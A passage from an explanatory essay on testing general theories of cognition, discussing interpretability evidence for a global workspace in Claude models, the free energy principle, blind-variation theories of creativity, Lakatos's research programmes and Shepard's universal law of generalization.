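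For example, they gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

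A sceptic might say that any representation of a spider would have done. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for various concepts by other methods and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside was small: for the reports in the table below, it typically made up only 6 or 7 percent of the direction's variance. They then made the exchange with one part at a time:

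| What they exchanged | New item among the model's top five reports | Reasoning gave the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The reasoning tests used 90 questions. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space indirectly, the remainder's figure fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. So although the J-space is a small part of what the model represents, it has a disproportionate effect on reports and reasoning.

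Another claim of global workspace theory is that many processes can use the same information. The researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in sentences that called for different facts about them, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange, which is fairly modest support for the claim. Countries worked best and numbers worst, possibly because the lens has only one direction per token and the model may represent numbers some other way.

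The theory could most easily have failed the test of routine processing, which shouldn't need the workspace. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, Claude then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude broke lines at about the right width without any sign of the character count in the J-space, but the count appeared there when a question required it.

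Removing the ten strongest directions at each position had a similarly uneven effect. With the heaviest removal, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely declined. However, the distinction between routine and flexible tasks could become circular, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one might define a language model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. The experiments on language and line width are better evidence because people would have called writing the next word routine before seeing the results.

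### How good is the match?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the brain version of the theory, think the match is close. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also list several differences. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep activity going, whereas information passes through Claude's layers in one direction for each token. They also expected workspace neurons to be a special type with long connections, but the J-space consists of directions in ordinary units that carry other information too.

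They also pointed out that the first draft hadn't shown *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the inputs for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. The early layers reflected the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, its state usually settled close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. This is the right sort of test for a theory, because the state could have kept reflecting the mixture through every layer.

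The workspace's capacity looked like a mismatch, because the J-space holds about 25 active directions at a time, whereas human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that many of these directions belong to a single idea. That could have been an excuse, but a further experiment gave it some support. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole set showed up, including animals it hadn't read yet, as if the model were representing the category.

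They don't treat every difference this strictly. They call the lack of dedicated neurons an implementation detail that hardly matters for whether machines can have conscious processing, and suggest that successive layers might stand in for the brain's loops. They may be right, but if neither dedicated neurons nor loops are necessary, the theory now makes weaker claims about what a workspace is, and more systems will count as having one. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious and don't claim to have found the full architecture the theory describes.

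The commentary isn't a fully independent check either. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the company invited it and that Dehaene and Naccache's model inspired much of the research. The two exchanged drafts with Anthropic's researchers, and Dehaene used Claude to help with their first draft. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This is useful, but it is much less than a replication of the main experiments.

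Even so, this comparison is much better than the three mappings in Arjonilla García's thesis. The researchers identified the J-space by one property, its connection with speech, then tested whether it had others and compared it with the rest of the model's state. The lens is a fixed linear calculation for each layer, so any reasoning that appears in its output is unlikely to come from the lens itself.

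The result shows that a system without neurons can have at least part of an organisation that neuroscientists proposed for brains. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing. Two kinds of system are slim evidence for that claim, and even if it were true, it would explain little about a slime mould that only has to find food.

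The finding neither confirms nor refutes the three-component theory. A defender could say that concepts compete for the workspace and that whatever admits them is the selector, but Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism that admits representations to the J-space. In an arithmetic example, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times2+7$. This looks like a calculation rather than a series of trials, but it wouldn't contradict Arjonilla García, because his definitions would count it as intelligence, not cognition.

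### How independent are these cases?

Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing. People write down what they can report, so if human brains have a workspace, its contents have shaped the text. A network that learns to predict this text might acquire a similar organisation by imitating the people who wrote it. The J-space was present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so that training didn't create it. But by then the model had already learned from human text.

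We would expect to find a workspace in Claude if any flexible reasoner develops one, but also if language models acquire one from people, so finding one hardly favours either hypothesis. It still counts against a third hypothesis, that only brains can have a workspace.

Human design also matters, because a workspace is less surprising in a system built with a shared channel than in one without. Engineers designed language models of this type so that every layer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, which already makes information widely available. This design doesn't explain everything, because the J-space has far more influence than other parts of the list.

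For the same reason, the agreement between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They come from one company and presumably learned from similar text, so they resemble species that inherited a trait from a common ancestor. AlphaEvolve isn't independent either, since its language models had learned from human code.

A network that had never learned from people would be a better case. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Researchers would have a good chance to look for a workspace in it, although they would need a lens for moves instead of words. It would be a poor place to look for a selector, because its designers gave it a search procedure that compares possible moves. To look for one, they would need a network that learned to solve unfamiliar problems without human examples or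 a built-in search. If that network developed a generator and a selector during training, the three-component theory would have its first fairly independent artificial case, provided that the same analysis didn't also find them in an untrained network.

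## Can a theory that fits every system be refuted?

If a researcher finds a generator and a selector in every network she examines, trained or untrained, critics will probably call her theory unfalsifiable. The philosopher Karl Popper popularized the term by arguing that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. In disputes over general theories, people use the term for three different complaints.

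A theory may rule nothing out. "Every animal acts according to its nature" fits whatever an animal does if we learn its nature only by watching it. A theory may also be too vague. "Practice improves performance" could be false, but it specifies no amount or timescale, so almost any progress by a piano pupil fits. Or the theory may be precise, but its defenders adjust the mapping after seeing the result.

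No experiment can test a theory that forbids nothing. A theorist can repair a vague theory by adding details, and researchers can prevent late adjustments by publishing their mapping before the experiment. The three-component theory forbids a cognitive system without a selector, but it can still be criticized as vague and open to late adjustments.

### What flexibility costs

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory A gives outcome 4 a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. Theory B gives every outcome 0.1. If outcome 4 occurs, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or nine. A gives each of the other outcomes only about 0.011, so if one of them occurs, the odds shift towards B by the same factor. Outcome 4 can support A this strongly only because A gives the other outcomes low probabilities, and so risks losing as much support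 if one of them occurs.

Now suppose that A predicts nothing until someone supplies a mapping, and that there are ten equally plausible mappings, each with a different favourite outcome. A's supporter waits for the result, which is outcome 7. She picks the mapping that favours 7 and announces that A gave this outcome a probability of 0.9. But she would have said the same about any other outcome. The probability that A gave to outcome 7 before the experiment is an average over the ten mappings:

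$$P(7\mid A)=\tfrac{1}{10}\times0.9+\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{0.1}{9}=0.1$$

B also gave it a probability of 0.1, so the odds don't change. Choosing the mapping late hides this, because she reports the mapping that worked and leaves out the nine she would have used if the result had been different.

She may still learn from the first result which mapping to try next. If she keeps that mapping for a second experiment of the same kind and outcome 7 occurs again, the second result supports A. The first result raised the probability of her mapping (assuming A is true) from 0.1 to 0.9, so A now gives outcome 7 a probability of about 0.81, and the odds shift in A's favour by a factor of about eight. If outcome 2 occurs instead and she switches to the mapping that favours 2, the odds shift against A by a factor of nearly five, whatever she reports.

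### What the free energy principle states

The free energy principle has attracted all three complaints. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the 2000s as an account of the brain, and he and his colleagues later extended it to living things and other self-organising systems. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that an organism spends its life in a limited range of characteristic states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. To stay in that range, an organism has to avoid *surprise*, which here means how improbable a sensory input $o$ is under a model, $-\ln P(o)$, not a feeling.

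An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the input. It can reduce another quantity, the *variational free energy*:

$$F=-\ln P(o)+D\bigl(Q(\theta)\,\|\,P(\theta\mid o)\bigr)$$

Here $Q(\theta)$ is the organism's current "belief" about the hidden cause $\theta$, and $D$ measures how far that belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. Since $D$ is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise.

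Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. In its model, a cat and the wind are equally likely, and the chance of a rustle is 80 percent with a cat and 20 percent with the wind. The overall probability of a rustle is therefore 0.5, and the surprise is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the mouse still gives both causes equal probability after the rustle, its free energy is about 0.92. Raising the probability of a cat to 80 percent, as Bayes' rule requires, lowers the free energy to 0.69. Perception can't reduce it any further, but the mouse can avoid more rustles by running to its burrow. Friston and his colleagues call this combination of perception and action *active inference*.

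A well-known objection to Friston's free energy principle is that animals should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them. Friston replies that surprise depends on the animal's model, so a dark room is very surprising to a creature that expects light and food. This reply is consistent, but woodlice do spend their days in the dark, and we can explain that by saying they expect darkness. If we infer an animal's expectations from its behaviour, its behaviour can't contradict the principle.

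This flexibility rests on the complete class theorem, which Andrews (2021) cites in *The math is not the territory*. According to the theorem, any decision procedure is, under certain assumptions, the best one for somebody with suitable prior beliefs. So we can describe even a moth that flies into a candle as acting sensibly on its expectations.

### A principle and not a hypothesis?

Many supporters of the free energy principle accept that no observation can refute it, and they don't see this as a defect. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares it with Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the path of a thrown ball once they have described the particular case. The review adds that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena.

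*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that nobody can test the principle, but rejects the comparison with least action. Physicists who use least action also make the empirical claim that minimising an action describes real systems well, which could have been false for most systems. The paper suggests a closer parallel in Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conservation laws. For example, if the laws governing a system stay the same over time, its energy is conserved. Experiments can't refute the theorem, but they can show whether a given system has the symmetry.

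The mathematics of the free energy principle applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examines these conditions for simple linear systems with random disturbances and concludes that they hold only in a narrow range of cases. If this criticism extends to living things, the principle covers far fewer of them than its supporters hope, though that wouldn't refute the mathematics.

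*Response to Karl Friston*, a blog post on the philosophy of neuroscience, defends the free energy principle as an idealisation. Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb to the same height on another is strictly true only without friction. But experimenters can check that the law becomes more accurate as they polish the slopes. A supporter of the free energy principle would similarly need a way to tell how far a real animal is from the ideal case and how much error to expect as a result.

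Andrews takes the mathematical defence further than most supporters do and calls the principle an empty formalism. Andrews distinguishes a model's *structure*, the bare mathematics, from its *construal*, which connects the mathematics with something in the world. For example, Alfred Lotka published a set of equations in 1910 to describe chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. The equations alone aren't about fish or chemicals, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are true until somebody says what the symbols stand for.

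According to Andrews, asking whether the free energy principle is falsifiable is a category error of this kind. Only "FEP models", which add a construal, can make predictions. Materialists and dualists, and people with opposite views on mental representations, have all claimed that the principle supports their views because they built different models with the same mathematics.

This is a good way to sort out the debate, but a formalism without content can't be a general theory of cognition, any more than algebra can. Andrews therefore objects when Friston's colleagues write that the principle "explains" how living things persist. The blog post *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and points out that the same is true of every proven theorem. If so, the principle's fit with all living things isn't evidence for it.

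### Where does the organism end?

The principle needs a boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and its supporters use a *Markov blanket* to draw it. In statistics, a variable's blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) accept this as a tool for inference, which they call a "Pearl blanket" after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They object to the "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be the physical boundary of an agent.

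Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick deliberately, in which case the brain sends a command to the same neurons. If we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer hit the knee makes a command from the brain less likely. The hammer is therefore part of the command's Markov blanket, and if that blanket is the boundary of the patient, the hammer is part of the patient's sensory surface.

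A more detailed model could include the tendon that the hammer strikes. The tendon would then replace the hammer in the blanket, which looks more sensible. But Bruineberg and colleagues use this change to show that the blanket's location depends on the model, which depends on the available data and the modeller's purposes. A defender who can choose the level of detail after seeing a result can also move the blanket.

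Ramstead and colleagues had described their approach as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", but they also thought that the relevant boundary depends partly on what researchers want to explain. In the published exchange over the criticism, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) objects to over-flexibility and places the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that inferring physical boundaries from a statistical tool is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two uses rather than a sharp divide.

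Vagueness is a separate problem. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that applications of the principle differ in their generative models, approximations and proposals about what neurons do. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the principle doesn't identify the variables needed to understand the brain at either a coarse or a fine level. Researchers who want a prediction have to supply these details themselves.

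### A prediction about neurons in a dish

Takuya Isomura and his colleagues supplied them for networks of rat neurons. Their earlier experiments showed mainly that the free-energy principle fits, which is weak evidence for a principle that fits so much. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* concluded that the neurons' behaviour was "entirely consistent with the free-energy principle", and *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) again asked whether the responses were consistent with it.

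Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, made a riskier prediction. They grew brain cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Once a second, each of 32 electrodes either gave a pulse or did not, depending on two hidden sources that switched on and off at random. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75 percent and source 2 with a probability of 25 percent, and the other half did the reverse. The task is like separating two voices recorded by 32 microphones. Over 100 sessions, each with about four minutes of stimulation, some neurons came to respond mostly to source 1 and others mostly to source 2.

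The researchers modelled each culture as a simple one-layer network. They used the first ten sessions to estimate its starting connection strengths and firing thresholds, then calculated how the connections would change over the remaining ninety if the network reduced its free energy by the steepest route. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted strengths stayed below 4 percent. They also report predicting more than 80 percent of the neurons' responses in the last session.

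They also predicted that two drugs would disrupt learning. In the model, the firing threshold represents the network's estimate of how likely a source is to be on. The right value was 0.5, and simulated networks learned poorly at 0.2 or 0.8. Diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, should act like the low value, and bicuculline, which makes them more excitable, should act like the high one. Both drugs did disrupt learning. This is weaker evidence than the predictions for later sessions, because a neuroscientist who didn't use the free energy principle might also expect learning to suffer when neurons are much too quiet or much too active.

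The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform this sort of inference. But the evidence supports one model built from the principle, not the principle itself. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that applying the principle requires committing to a particular process theory. If their error had been 40 percent, they would have had good reason to try a different network, and the result would not have refuted the principle.

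The success isn't evidence for the principle alone either. In this model, free energy is mathematically identical to a cost function that the researchers derived from the equations for the neurons' activity. Someone who had never heard of free energy could have minimised the same function and made the same predictions. The researchers also checked the predictions against connection strengths that were themselves estimates, obtained by fitting the same kind of network to the later recordings.

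Still, one assumption in the experiment came from the principle and could have been wrong. Isomura and colleagues assumed that a single function governs both how the neurons fire and how their connections change, but the neurons could have followed two unrelated rules. The result makes this assumption more credible for these cultures, and repeated successes in intact brains would make it more credible there too. Whether the result supports the principle also depends on what rival theories predict. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt that active inference's predictions differ enough from those of other theories to make it falsifiable.

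### Blind variation in human creativity

A theory from psychology more closely resembles the three-component theory. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought, like every other gain in knowledge, depends on *blind variation and selective retention*. This requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the selected ones.

In Campbell's definition, attempts are blind if a correct one is no more likely to come up than an incorrect one, and if an attempt that follows a failure is not a correction of it. Blind attempts need not be random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is searching blindly if that order has nothing to do with which key fits. The ball-throwing robot that corrects its error isn't blind in this sense. Even the robot that selects among variants stops being blind in its second cycle, when it tries speeds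 close to the best one so far.

People correct their errors too, so the definition seems to make the theory false. Campbell replied that any knowledge that guides a search must have come from earlier blind variation, either in the person's own past or in the evolution of their species. This may be right, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Whenever a psychologist finds someone searching in an informed way, a defender can assume an earlier blind search that nobody observed.

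Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to develop Campbell's idea, drew a more definite prediction from it. If creative people can't tell which of their ideas will succeed, their success rate shouldn't improve with experience, and someone who produces twice as much should have about twice as many successes. He called this the *equal-odds rule*.

Later studies of careers give the rule mixed support. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is about equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of her papers. In 2018, Lu Liu and colleagues found that the best works of artists, film directors and scientists tend to cluster in hot streaks, which a simple version of the rule doesn't predict. These studies do test the rule, but only on finished works. A mathematician could reason carefully through every step of a proof and still be unable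 to guess how often others will cite it.

Liane Gabora, another psychologist who studies creativity, thinks the comparison with Darwinian evolution fails. Selection explains adaptation in biology because mutations aren't directed towards what the organism needs. If a designer's first ideas are already likely to work, how she produced them explains much of their success, and selection explains less. Gabora also denies that thinkers usually choose among separate, finished candidates. On her account, a person often has a single half-formed idea and changes it by considering it in one context after another.

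From about 2011, Simonton replaced the sharp distinction between blind and guided variation with a matter of degree. He gave each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: the initial probability $p$ that the person comes up with it, its usefulness $u$, and her prior knowledge $v$ of how useful it is. He then defined the idea's *sightedness* $s$, the opposite of blindness, and its creativity $c$:

$$s=p\,u\,v,\qquad c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

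These definitions are much clearer than Campbell's, and they allow for the informed guesses that critics had pointed to. But they also settle the main question in advance. For any values of $p$, $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{c}\le\sqrt{u}\le1$$

An idea with a creativity of 0.81 therefore can't have a sightedness above 0.01. The later definitions made the theory's terms easier to measure, but they also imply that highly creative ideas are almost blind, so psychologists can no longer test this central claim. They can still test the equal-odds rule, and they could try to measure $p$ and $v$, for instance by asking people which of their ideas will do well.

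Arjonilla García allows his generator to use heuristics, so evidence that people search in an informed way doesn't count against his theory. But he then loses the equal-odds rule, which depends on the generator being blind. Gabora's point about single half-formed ideas still applies to his theory, unless he counts every stage of such an idea as a variant.

### When is it reasonable to protect a theory?

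The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists would abandon too many good theories if they gave each one up at its first failure. In 1970 he proposed judging a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core*. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters keep the core and change the *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around it. They may do this as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these succeed, in which case Lakatos called the programme *progressive*. In a *degenerating* programme, the changes only accommodate known results.

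Le Verrier's treatment of Uranus meets this standard because he also said where to look for the extra planet. The worked example with ten mappings gives a reason for the standard. The result that prompted a change of mapping is no evidence for the change, but the next result can be strong evidence for it.

In 2007 the psychologist Richard Cooper applied Lakatos's ideas to cognitive architectures, which critics had dismissed because nobody can refute them directly. Newell had already appealed to Lakatos in defence of Soar. Cooper argued that Soar's developers had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely, but that an architecture can be good science without being directly falsifiable if its developers follow those principles. They should decide which assumptions to protect and plan what to change when the others fail.

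Newell's version of Soar had one learning mechanism, and Soar's developers later added others, along with new kinds of memory. They gave up an important claim about the mind if the single mechanism belonged to the theory's core, but made a routine improvement if it belonged to the belt. An outsider can't tell which they did unless they had said beforehand where the mechanism belonged.

Bruineberg and colleagues judge part of the work on free energy similarly. They say that the project of inferring which model of the world an organism uses may not be directly refutable, but that it guides an active research programme, and the quality of that research will eventually decide whether the project survives. By Lakatos's standard, moving from consistency in the early culture experiments to prediction in 2023 was progress. That progress would count more for the principle if the assumption that firing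 and learning share one function kept leading researchers to results they wouldn't otherwise have looked for.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, pointed out that Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, so a patient defender can always say that a degenerating programme is about to recover. The standard is more useful for deciding which programme to fund than for deciding which theory is false.

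### Wang's criteria

Pei Wang, a computer scientist, proposes a different standard in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He wants a theory that describes natural intelligence and that engineers can use to build artificial intelligence. It should begin with a working definition of intelligence that roughly agrees with ordinary usage and isn't so narrow that only humans qualify, or so broad that every existing computer does. Wang also asks for clear and consistent concepts, as few unnecessary details as possible, and assumptions that the theorist states and justifies openly. The solutions should be specific enough to implement with existing technology.

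These requirements are sensible, and the last one helps prevent vagueness, because a programmer can't turn a metaphor into a working program. But a theory could meet all of them and still be wrong about brains. Wang expects a theory to summarise and explain observations of natural intelligence, but unlike Lakatos, he doesn't include new predictions among his requirements. He concludes that most proposals fail these requirements and presents his own theory, with a system called NARS, as an attempt to satisfy them. His argument would be more persuasive if someone without a theory to promote had set the requirements.

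### The three-component theory by both standards

In Lakatos's terms, the core of Arjonilla García's theory is the claim that every cognitive system has the three components, while the mappings and the meaning of "model" belong to the protective belt. So far, changes to the belt have not produced a successful new prediction, and his 2019 paper with Kobayashi didn't offer one. A defender who now maps the theory onto neural networks, which the thesis had largely dismissed, is responding to their success, so the mapping doesn't count in the theory's favor.

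Calling this a degenerating programme would be a bit harsh, because a programme needs people who work on it over many years, and this theory has little more than a thesis. By Lakatos's standard, somebody could take it up and protect its core for a while, but that standard gives no reason to believe the theory in the meantime.

The theory does better on some of Wang's criteria. It is simple, with three components and four steps, and Arjonilla García is open about his assumptions, including those he accepts partly on faith. It does worse on the working definition. If intelligence means running existing methods, every pocket calculator is intelligent, which is what Wang wants to avoid. If we use Arjonilla García's "cognition" instead, calculators no longer count, but evolution and perhaps prions do, and few people would use the word that way.

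Wang also warns against theories that treat one biological process as the only route to intelligence. He mentions attempts to simulate evolution as closely as possible, which he thinks will produce artificial evolution, not artificial intelligence. Arjonilla García's theory is more abstract, since it doesn't require genes or organisms. But it still requires every cognitive system to follow the general form of evolution, without showing that no other form would work.

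Implementable detail is the hardest requirement for the theory to meet. The thesis includes a design for an architecture, but the theory doesn't specify which heuristics the generator should use, how many variants it should produce or how strict the selector should be. Two engineers who followed the theory faithfully could build machines with almost nothing in common, and if one worked and the other didn't, the theory would fit both results.

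## What evidence could separate rival general theories?

A theory that specifies quantities can be wrong by a measurable amount, and psychology has at least one very general claim of this kind. An animal that learns something about one object usually applies it to similar objects. A bird that gets sick from eating a butterfly will avoid others that look like it. Psychologists call this *generalization*. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that it declines with distance in the same way for all kinds of stimuli:

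$$G(d)=e^{-kd}$$

Here $G$ is the strength of generalization between two stimuli, $d$ is how far apart they are in "psychological space", and $k$ sets how steeply $G$ falls as $d$ grows. If one unit of distance halves generalization, two units reduce it to a quarter and three to an eighth. Shepard meant the law to hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe.

### A law with a formula

One way to measure generalization is to ask people to identify stimuli and count their mistakes. If $p_{xy}$ is the probability that someone identifies $x$ as $y$, Shepard's measure is

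$$G_{xy}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}$$

Suppose a listener hears "b" as "d" 20 percent of the time and "d" as "b" 5 percent of the time, and gets each right 80 percent of the time. Then $G$ is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

Physical measurements are a poor guide to psychological distance. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the spectrum, but violet looks more like red than green does. Shepard used *multidimensional scaling*, which arranges stimuli as points so that more similar stimuli lie closer together. The procedure assumes that similarity falls with distance but leaves the shape of the curve open, and with many stimuli the distances constrain each other. The reasoning therefore need not be circular, even though the distances come from the same mistakes that the law is supposed to explain.

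Take three colours A, B and C. The distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If the law is true, it follows that

$$G_{AC}\ge G_{AB}\,G_{BC}$$

If $G_{AB}$ is 0.5 and $G_{BC}$ is 0.4, then under the exponential law $G_{AC}$ must be at least 0.2. If generalization followed the bell-shaped curve $e^{-d^2}$ and the colours lay on a straight line, $G_{AC}$ would be about 0.04. A careful measurement of 0.04 would contradict the exponential law wherever we placed the three points. A supporter would have to say that the law is only approximate, or that no proper distances exist between these colours.

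The main advantage of a quantitative law over a list of components is that a failed prediction is harder to explain away. Rearranging the colours cannot turn 0.04 into 0.2, whereas someone who claims that a system has a selector somewhere can keep looking for it in other places.

Shepard found the exponential pattern for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, with the colour results coming from both people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) reports the same pattern in bees that had learned where a reward was relative to a landmark. The bee result is particularly useful because Cheng derived the scales for distance and direction from theory, which avoids the worry about circularity.

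Shepard also had an explanation. The butterflies that make a bird sick occupy some region of its psychological space, but the bird doesn't know how large the region is. In one dimension, a region of length $s$ that contains the first butterfly also contains another at distance $d$ with probability $1-d/s$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $d$. The bird has to average over the possible lengths. If it gives them the weights $k^2se^{-ks}$, the average is

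$$\int_d^\infty\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)k^2se^{-ks}\,ds=e^{-kd}$$

Many other weights give nearly the same curve. The derivation doesn't involve neurons or any other mechanism, so the law can apply to such different animals.

### One curve, several explanations

The cognitive scientist Chris Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), derived the curve from different assumptions. He supposed that a perceiver can take in only a limited amount of information and that each error has a cost, $L(x,y)$, for mistaking $x$ for $y$. The perceiver that keeps its average cost as low as possible within this limit will perceive $x$ as $y$ with probability

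$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{-kL(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $q(y)$ is how often it perceives $y$ overall and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When we put this into Shepard's measure, $q$ and $Z$ cancel. If errors in both directions cost the same and correct answers cost nothing, the result is $G=e^{-kL}$, which is Shepard's law with the cost of an error in place of distance.

Sims applied this to nine published experiments on stimuli ranging from tastes to musical timbres, and it fitted almost perfectly. But he estimated the costs from the same mistakes, and his formula makes generalization an exponential function of cost whenever the model fits those mistakes. His three other predictions are better evidence because they could distinguish his account from Shepard's:

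- **Steepness.** The curve's slope should depend on how much information gets through. In a classic experiment, people identified consonants in six levels of noise. Sims predicted the slope for each level without adjusting any parameter, and the data followed his predictions closely. Earlier accounts had left the slope free.
- **Asymmetry.** In an experiment on loudness, people lost more points for overestimating than for underestimating in one condition. The costs that Sims inferred were lopsided in that condition only, whereas distance is the same in both directions.
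- **Machines.** Any efficient system should show the curve. Sims treated the JPEG method of compressing photographs as a participant, with altered pixels as its mistakes, and found an exponential curve there too.

The JPEG result supports Sims's explanation, but it makes the law less useful as a principle of cognition, because few people would call JPEG a cognitive system. All cognitive systems could still obey the law, but finding the curve in a slime mould would be weak evidence that the mould thinks.

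Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that the pattern follows from properties that any reasonable perceptual scale must have. For example, a curve must be exponential if adding a constant to every distance leaves its shape unchanged. If Frank is right, the curve by itself is poor evidence for either Shepard's explanation or Sims's. The experiments with noise and payoffs are more useful for separating the explanations, since each explanation has to account for how the curve changes.

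### Newer tests

The largest test of the law so far is Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*. Earlier studies had mostly used small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 ratings of similarity from earlier work and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people, who had to say how likely it was that one animal, fruit or vegetable had a made-up enzyme if another one had it. The table gives the share of the variation in these judgments that each type of curve explained:

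| Judgments | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Similarity, fruits | 58% | 56% | 44% |
| Similarity, vegetables | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Enzyme, animals | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Enzyme, fruits | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| Enzyme, vegetables | 20% | 19% | 18% |

The exponential curve fit better than the straight line every time, but a quadratic curve fit about as well. On the enzyme question, which is closer to what Shepard meant by generalization, even the straight line was only about two percentage points behind. Marjieh and colleagues also let their exponential curve level off above zero, which the simple formula doesn't allow. For the enzyme question about vegetables, it levelled off at about 0.38.

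The evidence for the universal law of generalization seems robust for the law in its broadest form, which only requires generalization to fall steeply at first and then more slowly as stimuli become less similar. The evidence that the curve is exactly exponential is weaker, and the broad form rules out much less than the exponential form does.

Alvarez, in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, reports the exponential pattern in a freer task, where people made up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with how different they were. An older paper, *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, describes a simple artificial network that produced an approximately exponential curve, but it represented stimuli in a way that was mathematically equivalent to a special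 case of Shepard's theory. So the network shows that the theory can run as a learning program, but it isn't an independent test of the theory.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, point out that Shepard's original version of the law covers only generalization from one stimulus to one other, and only stimuli that can be represented as points in a continuous space. Frank notes that exceptions to the exponential pattern often follow a bell-shaped curve. Psychologists have kept the law despite these exceptions. A formula therefore doesn't stop people from protecting a theory, but it lets everyone see what the exceptions are and how large they are.

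### Tests that any system could take

Generalization is only one capacity, but some researchers have tried to design tests of intelligence as a whole that people, animals and machines could all take. Such a test could help researchers choose a sample of cognitive systems without relying on the theory the sample is meant to test.

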